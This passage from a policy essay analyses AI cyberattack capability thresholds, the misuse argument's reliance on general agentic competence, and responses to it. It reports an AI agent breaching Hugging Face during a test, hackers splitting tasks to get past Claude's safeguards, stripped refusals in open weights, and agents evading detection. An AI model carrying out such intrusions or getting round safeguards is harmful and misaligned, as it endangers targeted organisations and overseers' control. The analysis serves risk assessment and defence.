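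This is good evidence for the exploit condition, but OpenAI published no success rates for these attempts, and one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. Outside tests by Irregular covered more targets, with more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest. Astra's failure against Irregular's fully hardened targets does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's results, because the two companies may mean different things by "hardened". The Frontier Model Forum finds little agreement on what counts as the best security practice.

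The evidence for the strategy condition is weaker. Breaking a browser is only part of an intrusion, and Astra failed many of its attempts at Irregular's long scenarios. AISI's Zero Energy range is closer to what the condition describes, because Astra had to work through a whole network with only an objective. A model needs to meet only one of the two conditions to be rated Critical, so the rating doesn't by itself establish that Astra can carry out a complete attack on a well-secured organisation.

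After reaching its conclusion, OpenAI required safeguards against malicious users and against harmful actions the model takes without authorisation. The company had already announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but the framework's wording for Critical had not changed when the company released Astra in September.

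### Narrow tests and vague words

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that many thresholds depend too heavily on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and are only weakly connected to evidence about real attacks. Astra's assessment partly supports this argument. OpenAI had to retire two of the tests it used for the High level, including its capture-the-flag challenges, because models had come close to the maximum score. But it replaced them with long, unattended attempts on real software, which are much less narrow.

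Critics also object to words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which developers can interpret as they like, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that these require judgement. The choice of baseline can matter even more. Suppose a developer applies stronger safeguards only if a new model raises a novice's chance of success by ten percentage points over the previous model. Ten successive models that each add four points would raise that chance from 1 to 41 percent without triggering the safeguards. A fixed baseline, such as the search engines and textbooks in Anthropic's early biology wording, avoids this problem.

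Many thresholds also don't make clear who is using the model. A developer might test whether a novice can use the model to attack a well-secured target and never learn what an expert could do with it. This matters more for thresholds based on uplift than for OpenAI's Critical level, which excludes human intervention.

Later events have only partly supported Jackson and colleagues' complaint that developers focus too much on novel threats. In January 2026, they described the automated takeover of a fully patched network as a low-probability event and multi-stage attack planning as a nascent ability. Models have since become much better at such planning. However, Jackson and colleagues also warned that focusing on extreme cases could distract developers from common attack methods, and the NCSC's findings that autumn fit that warning.

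One proposal is to replace yes-or-no thresholds with risk estimates from a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables with a probability for each link. The network could treat planning, recovery and adaptation as separate variables and show how the risk changes when one of them improves. So far, the proposal has been worked through for phishing, in which attackers trick people with fake messages. An estimate for unattended intrusions would need figures for how often agents recover from errors on defended networks, and few existing tests measure that.

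## Whether the general-intelligence premise returns

Capability thresholds that describe a model attacking by itself rest on a different misuse argument from those that describe an adviser. Set out like the uplift argument, the autonomous-attack argument is:

1. Some grave harms are out of most people's reach mainly because the intrusions that cause them take long, skilled work that those people can neither do nor pay for.
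2. Some of those people would do the harm if something did the work for them.
3. An AI agent can carry out such an intrusion, from the goal to the result, without competent human help.
4. Safeguards on models and defences on targets will not stop all of these attacks.

The conclusion is the same as before. The main change is in premise 3, where the AI does the whole job instead of supplying a scarce skill.

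Premise 3 doesn't mention general competence, and a worm satisfies a version of it. What it presupposes depends on how demanding the intrusion is, so it helps to divide the premise into two claims:

- *The demand claim:* the intrusion takes planning over many steps, recovery from errors and adaptation to unfamiliar systems.
- *The ability claim:* an AI agent can do all of that well enough without a competent person.

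The argument needs the ability claim only if the demand claim is true. The demand claim is true of an attack on one particular, well-run power company, but mostly false of an attack on whichever of 100,000 websites are unpatched, because a fixed routine will find plenty of victims. Both kinds of attack can do grave harm, so anyone who uses the argument should specify which one they mean.

### Four meanings of "general"

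The word "general" can mean at least four things when people apply it to an attacking agent.

| Meaning | What the agent could do | Does the argument need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in many subjects | Practise law or medicine as well as hack | No |
| Transfer to new systems within one subject | Work through a network unlike any it has met | Yes, if the attacker wants a particular target |
| Working without supervision | Run for hours with nobody correcting it | Yes |
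| Having goals of its own | Decide for itself that something is worth attacking | No |

An agent that knew only about computers could satisfy premise 3. It also would not need goals of its own, because the person in premise 2 supplies the goal. An agent that decides to look for a password is choosing a step towards that person's goal, which is part of planning.

An autonomous attacker must work without supervision, but doing so is weak evidence of competence. The Morris worm had less supervision in 1988 than Claude had in the 2025 espionage campaign, when people approved each major step. The models that solved the Zero Energy range transferred their skill to a network nobody had prepared them for, which the worm could not do.

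Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, draws a similar distinction while arguing that people should not build AGI. He defines AGI as the combination of three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (broad scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system can have one or two of these without the others. In early 2025, he described existing systems as capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope.

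An agent that carries out cyberattacks unattended needs a lot of autonomy and a lot of intelligence in one subject. It is harder to say how much generality it needs, because Aguirre's definition of generality combines adaptability with broad scope. The agent needs adaptability but could do without broad scope. Aguirre also counts long-range, flexible planning as part of autonomy. General agentic competence therefore includes parts of both autonomy and generality but is not equivalent to either.

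This causes a problem for Aguirre's alternative to AGI, "Tool AI", which can be very capable but doesn't combine all three properties at a high level. Aguirre thinks societies can govern the risks of such tools, and would give developers of more limited systems some protection from strict liability. But a specialised intrusion agent that always obeyed its user would also avoid the combination, and its obedience would make it more useful to a criminal. Aguirre's proposal to regulate AI in tiers according to risk could cover such an agent, but the liability rule might not.

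Premise 3 requires a little less than general agentic competence, which applies to any subject matter. An agent that could plan, recover and adapt only on computer networks would be enough. The evidence on whether anyone could build one is mixed. Agents make similar planning mistakes in hacking and in other long tasks, but a specialised hacking model was roughly competitive with general ones in 2025.

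### Whether the premise returns in full

One could argue that autonomous attacks bring back everything the uplift argument dropped, so a warning about them is really a warning about AGI. This position is a reconstruction, and the nearest published view is in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible. Someone who agreed with that rebuttal could extend it to autonomous attacks.

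They might start by pointing out that a serious attack takes more than computing skill. The Binance thieves conducted fake job interviews and studied who worked with whom. Attackers may also have to recognise which stolen documents matter, or launder stolen money. Together, these tasks cover a good part of what educated people do. The models that are best at intrusions are also already general. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes Claude Mythos, which found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, as a general-purpose language model.

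*AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, offers some further support. Schneier uses "hack" to mean anything a system permits that its designers neither expected nor wanted. By that definition, a tax loophole is a vulnerability and a tax avoidance strategy is an exploit. He expects AI to find such hacks in tax codes, financial regulations and political systems as well as in software. If the same ability works on both software and tax law, it is not confined to one subject.

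This position confuses the abilities an attack requires with the abilities today's attacking systems happen to have. The models that solved Zero Energy did not need to deceive anybody, launder money or understand tax law. The misuse argument also already includes a person, who can conduct the interviews and spend the proceeds.

The position is more plausible if "unattended" means that nobody helps at any point, from choosing the victim to using what was stolen. An agent that could do everything the Binance thieves did would need skill in several subjects and would be much closer to general intelligence than one that can only get through a network. But premise 3 doesn't require such an agent.

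### Whether only general agentic competence returns

A more modest view is that the misuse argument requires AI that can plan, recover from failures and adapt, but not AI that can do most of what people do. Schneier comes close to this view, writing that AI hacking requires no major breakthrough and will become more common as AIs get better at solving problems autonomously. This explanation relies on a broad ability short of AGI, but treating that ability as a premise of the misuse argument is an interpretation of Schneier's explanation.

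This view fits attacks on chosen targets well. If no person does the planning and troubleshooting, the AI must do it or the attack will depend on luck.

The premise is weakest in assuming that the competence is general. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that cyberoffence is an urgent risk because it has "unique properties that allow agents to carry it out autonomously". If they are right, an agent's ability to plan and recover on a network may be little evidence of how well it would do elsewhere.

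These properties plausibly include quick feedback, failures with few consequences, and training exercises that a computer can mark. A long negotiation has few of these properties.

One could test this by giving the same agents long tasks in several subjects, some with quick feedback and some with slow. If the agents did well only with quick feedback, the returning premise would be about agentic competence on computers. If they did about as well with slow feedback, it would be about general agentic competence. Even the narrower premise requires a more capable AI than the uplift argument did, and an attack on a chosen, unfamiliar network takes at least that much ability.

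### Whether a narrow agent or a pipeline is enough

A third view is that the argument needs no premise about general competence, because simpler systems can carry out the attacks. The security company Adversa AI writes in *AI-driven exploitation is here* that "you do not need Mythos to do most of this work", citing AISLE's analysis. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) argues that an agent can be useful without being better than people at a task, as long as it excels in speed, scale, scope or sophistication. Neither source concludes that unattended attacks need no general competence, so this view is also a reconstruction.

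Doing "most of this work" is a weak standard for an attack chain. If cheap tools can do 28 of 32 steps, the attack still fails unless a person or another system completes the other four. Speed or scale can make up for this when there are many similar targets, as worms and patch-exploiting pipelines show, but helps much less against a single target.

A pipeline also still requires competence, but from its designer. The designers of Incalmo and exploit_agent did much of the planning in advance. This planning can be reused in every later attack, so one competent designer can equip many users who have little competence. The old division of labour remains, except that the competent person and the attacker may be different people.

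This position is right about attacks on many similar targets, where the misuse argument still doesn't depend on claims about general capability. The designer of an attack on a chosen network, however, would have to foresee most of what the attacker would encounter. A pipeline that includes an adaptable model can avoid this problem, but only because the model supplies the competence that the fixed parts lack.

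### Whether the question is empty

Other critics would reject the question because "general" has no clear meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, calls AGI "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in its subtitle. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* similarly describes AGI as an ill-defined thought exercise that distracts from better-defined goals. It cites a survey in which 77 percent of experts prioritised AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI.

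These are objections to AGI as a concept or a goal. Extending them to the premises of the autonomous-attack argument is a reconstruction. The survey result is also about priorities, and people can understand a goal but choose not to pursue it.

The objection works against anyone who uses "general intelligence" in premise 3 without defining it. But one can restate the premise without that term, as the claim that an agent given only an objective can achieve it without help on a network whose layout and weaknesses it has not seen. AISI's Zero Energy range came close to testing this directly.

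"Unfamiliar" is still a matter of degree, though a tester could measure it. Suppose the tester builds pairs of equally difficult networks, one similar to what the agent met in training and one quite different. The agent's *transfer ratio* is then

$$T = \frac{\text{success rate on unfamiliar networks}}{\text{success rate on familiar networks}}$$

An agent that succeeds on 80 percent of familiar networks and 60 percent of unfamiliar ones has a ratio of 0.75. If it succeeds on only 4 percent of the unfamiliar ones, the ratio is 0.05, which suggests that it depends heavily on methods it has practised. Building fair pairs would be difficult, because outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained. But nobody would have to define intelligence, and disagreements about how high the ratio must be would be about risk rather than the meaning of a word.

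### Widening the definition of uplift

A defender of the original misuse argument could reply that nothing has changed, because the definition of uplift sets no limit on how much of the work the AI does. If the AI does all of it, the uplift is simply very large.

Marginal risk is a similar measure that would serve the same purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, recommends assessing this risk, which is the additional risk from releasing a model compared with existing models and other technology. The measure applies equally well to an adviser and an unattended agent. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes the breach as part of a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. If a malicious person had ordered that attack, both kinds of hacking would count as uplift under the wide definition.

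The wide definition is perfectly coherent, but it hides a change in what uplift depends on. Let $c$ be the chance that a person can hold a project together, and $k$ the chance that they have the knowledge it needs. If success requires both, and they are independent, a person with ordinary tools succeeds with probability $c\,k_0$. An adviser raises the knowledge term to $k_1$, so

$$U_{\text{adviser}} = c\,(k_1 - k_0)$$

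An agent that does the whole job succeeds with probability $a$, whoever uses it, so

$$U_{\text{agent}} = a - c\,k_0$$

Suppose that $k_0$ is 0.1, $k_1$ is 0.8 and $a$ is 0.6.

| User | Chance of holding the project together | Uplift from the adviser | Uplift from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 50% | 35 points | 55 points |
| Careless | 2% | 1.4 points | 59.8 points |

An AI that only gives advice can never add more than the user's own competence allows. An agent that carries out the attack itself helps a careless user more than a capable one, because the careless user would almost certainly have failed alone. The uplift for that user is therefore close to the agent's own success rate.

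Widening the definition therefore lets the argument keep the word "uplift", but it does not keep the argument independent of the general-intelligence premise. Under the wider definition, the claim that agents give large uplift to incompetent people is mostly a claim about how capable the agents are. The argument may still do without general competence if a narrow system can achieve the same success rate, but that would be because of how the system works rather than how uplift is defined.

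### Whether the return is a cost

People left general intelligence out of the misuse argument because critics disputed it. If the argument again needs a premise about general competence, those critics might seem able to raise the same objection again.

However, they were disputing a forecast about machines that did not yet exist. Agents have since solved Zero Energy and broken into Hugging Face. A person can accept that these agents planned, recovered and adapted without an opinion on when AGI will arrive. This observed premise is a much safer basis for an argument than the disputed forecast, even if it is a stronger claim than the premise it replaced.

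People can still overstate what has been observed. *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (Lawson 2026) criticises a post by the AI commentator Gary Marcus that listed several recent reports together, including one about AI agents accessing bank accounts and another about cyberattacks in Japan that might have involved AI. Lawson objects to conflating such reports to raise fear. Conflating them is also a poor way to support premise 3, because a report that AI was somehow involved doesn't establish who planned the attack or corrected its errors.

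The Hugging Face breach, the best evidence for the premise, shows that agents had the ability, at least as a group. It doesn't show that an ordinary criminal could get the same performance, since OpenAI's agents had large computing budgets and fewer safeguards than a public product. The premise is therefore well supported as a claim about what AI can do, but less so as a claim about what malicious people can use.

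### A reader who doubts AGI but accepts the attacks

Kapoor is close to a real example of someone who holds both views. In an episode summarised by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor argued that current AI systems are not technically on track for general intelligence. In the September 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that agents can carry out cyberoffence autonomously, which is consistent with that argument.

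Anyone who accepts the records of these attacks must also accept that some agents can plan, recover and adapt over long periods on computer networks. They can no longer dismiss a warning by saying that AI only repeats what it has read or always loses track after a few steps. They should also take premise 3 seriously for targets similar to those the agents have already broken into.

The same reader need not believe that AGI will ever arrive, that agents are competent at most human work, or that agents have lasting goals that conflict with ours. They can even reject the conclusion of the autonomous-attack argument by denying premise 4. Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that some security experts think people can test and largely control these dangers with familiar security measures and policy choices.

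A reader who doubts that AI is close to general intelligence still needs to explain why it can carry out cyberattacks. One reasonable explanation is that hacking is unusually suited to AI. If so, agents should remain much worse at long tasks where feedback is slow and mistakes have serious consequences. If they quickly improve at those tasks too, the reader's doubts about AGI should weaken, although the attacks alone don't require that.

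### General progress as a warning

If attacks on chosen targets require general agentic competence, progress on any long, difficult task is some evidence about attack capability. A developer can't assume a model is safe just because nobody trained it to hack. A large jump in the model's ability to finish long programming projects would be a good reason to test whether it can carry out intrusions before releasing it.

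The uplift argument gave less reason to test general competence. A model could become much better at running a software project without learning anything new about viruses, so a test of dangerous biological knowledge was a reasonable place to start. But when a model carries out a cyberattack unattended, its skill at managing a project is part of what makes it dangerous.

This bears on a dispute about how governments should respond. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) responds to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is unlike earlier general-purpose technologies partly because its risks can emerge without even its developers knowing. If skill at attacking is largely a by-product of general progress, Thompson is right about how these risks can emerge, whatever one thinks of the government restrictions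 Thompson supports.

General scores are still only a warning sign, because they may not reflect a model's special training in hacking or a better pipeline built around an old model. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they gave too little weight to the jaggedness of AI progress and so underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. Someone who relied only on an average of general scores could repeat that mistake.

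### Why withholding facts protects less

A safeguard that keeps dangerous facts from a novice works because the novice can't easily replace them. An agent that can search, experiment and learn from failure is better at replacing them. Suppose a developer removes $m$ facts that an attack needs, and the attacker recovers each one independently with probability $s$. The share of the original success rate that remains is

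$$s^m$$

A safeguard that withholds three necessary facts reduces a novice's success rate by more than 99 percent if the novice recovers each fact 20 percent of the time. It reduces an agent's success rate by about 27 percent if the agent recovers each fact 90 percent of the time.

AI as Normal Technology had already argued in March 2024 that withholding information would achieve little, though for a different reason. There was less reason to worry about what chatbots could tell people because information about making pathogens was readily available online, and the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them, and spreading the weapon.

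The same argument is less reassuring in cybersecurity. Many facts about attacks are public there too, but much of the remaining difficulty was in planning and troubleshooting, which AI agents can increasingly do. In biology, an attacker still needs materials and a laboratory. Filtering facts out of a model may therefore remain more useful for biology than for hacking, at least while physical work is a bottleneck.

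### What misuse and loss of control now share

Compared with the uplift argument, the autonomous-attack argument has more in common with Ngo's second species argument. Both involve AI agents that can carry out long plans in unfamiliar settings, although taking control of humanity's future would require a much wider range of skills than breaking into a network.

They still differ about goals, since only Ngo's argument needs agents whose own goals conflict with what people want. Schneier similarly distinguishes people who use AI to hack from AIs that hack on their own, without malice. Such an AI may do harm because its instructions left out limits that a person would take for granted. The Hugging Face breach is closer to this than to Ngo's scenario, because the agents were working on an assigned test, using methods that nobody wanted.

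Sharing a premise means that the arguments are no longer separate reasons for concern. Suppose a reader thinks each argument has a 30 percent chance of being sound. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 51 percent. Now suppose that both depend on the same premise about ability, which has a 50 percent chance of being true, and that each argument has an independent 60 percent chance of being sound if it is. Each still has a 30 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one is sound falls to

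$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.4^2) = 0.42$$

If the reader then becomes certain of the shared premise, the probability that each argument is sound rises to 60 percent, and the probability that at least one is sound rises to 84 percent. A shared premise makes the overall case weaker while people doubt the premise and much stronger once they have observed that it is true. But evidence that agents obey their users would weaken only the loss-of-control argument.

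### The reply from "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor would say that much of this debate concerns the wrong property. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue for focusing on power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, but unlike people who fear superintelligence, they think societies can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. In *At a glance*, they summarise another of their essays, from May 2025, as claiming that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

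The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that the main protection against misuse must come from outside the model, through measures such as email filters and more secure software. The same measures would help against an AI that acted against its user's wishes, so on this view the return of the general-competence premise changes little. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the shared premise requires a completely new set of defences.

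One of their reasons for putting defences outside the model is weaker for unattended agents. In their example of a phishing attack, a model might search public profiles and write a persuasive email. Neither task is malicious by itself. The harm comes from how the attacker combines them, which in this example is recorded only in the attacker's own code. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign exploited the same weakness by giving each copy of Claude a task that looked legitimate.

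An agent that plans a whole intrusion has to know how the tasks fit together, so it could in principle recognise an attack and refuse to continue, which a model that sees only one email can't do. But it may still be unable to tell a criminal from a security tester who has the owner's permission, and anyone with the weights of an open model can remove its refusals. General competence therefore gives safeguards inside the model more information to act on, but doesn't make them reliable.

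Their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute addresses misuse more directly. They had argued that AI would change the economy slowly because organisations take time to adopt new technology. In the essay, they point out that an attacker doesn't have to go through that process. The danger depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly hopeful about defenders. Fuzzers and symbolic execution tools have been "superhuman" at detecting flaws for years and are freely available, yet they became core tools of defence. Defenders also have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They want governments to help such organisations find and repair flaws, because restricting the best models may give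 defenders only a few months before open-weight models catch up.

However, the comparison with fuzzers covers only part of an attack. A fuzzer can reveal a flaw, but it doesn't then move through the network. The fact that societies coped with automated flaw detection is therefore limited evidence that they will cope with automated intrusions. Agents can also help defenders, but how much will depend on whether hospitals and schools can afford to act on what the agents find.

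By September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Kapoor and Narayanan had changed their minds on several points. They had paid too little attention to risks that arise while models are being developed and tested, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now think agents might soon make widespread cyberoffence possible, and that the evidence justifies urgent action. But they don't think this makes every rogue agent a potential catastrophe, and would rather identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each.

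They also think that extra investment in controlling agents would achieve more than the same investment in alignment, which tries to make an AI act as people intend. They believe known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but that controlling more capable agents will take further research.

This position is close to the view that agentic competence has returned as a premise for one subject only. Its strength depends largely on how unusual cyberoffence is. If agents become as capable of working unattended in many other areas as they are in cyberoffence, a policy of addressing one danger at a time will be harder to maintain, because each area would need its own defences before agents became good at causing harm there.

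Kapoor and Narayanan also see the recent incidents as support for their view that AI's effects develop gradually. The agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. Irregular's tests fit this, since GPT-6 Astra was barely better than its predecessor at evasion. But the public may get less warning if agents' ability to hide intrusions catches up with their ability to complete them.
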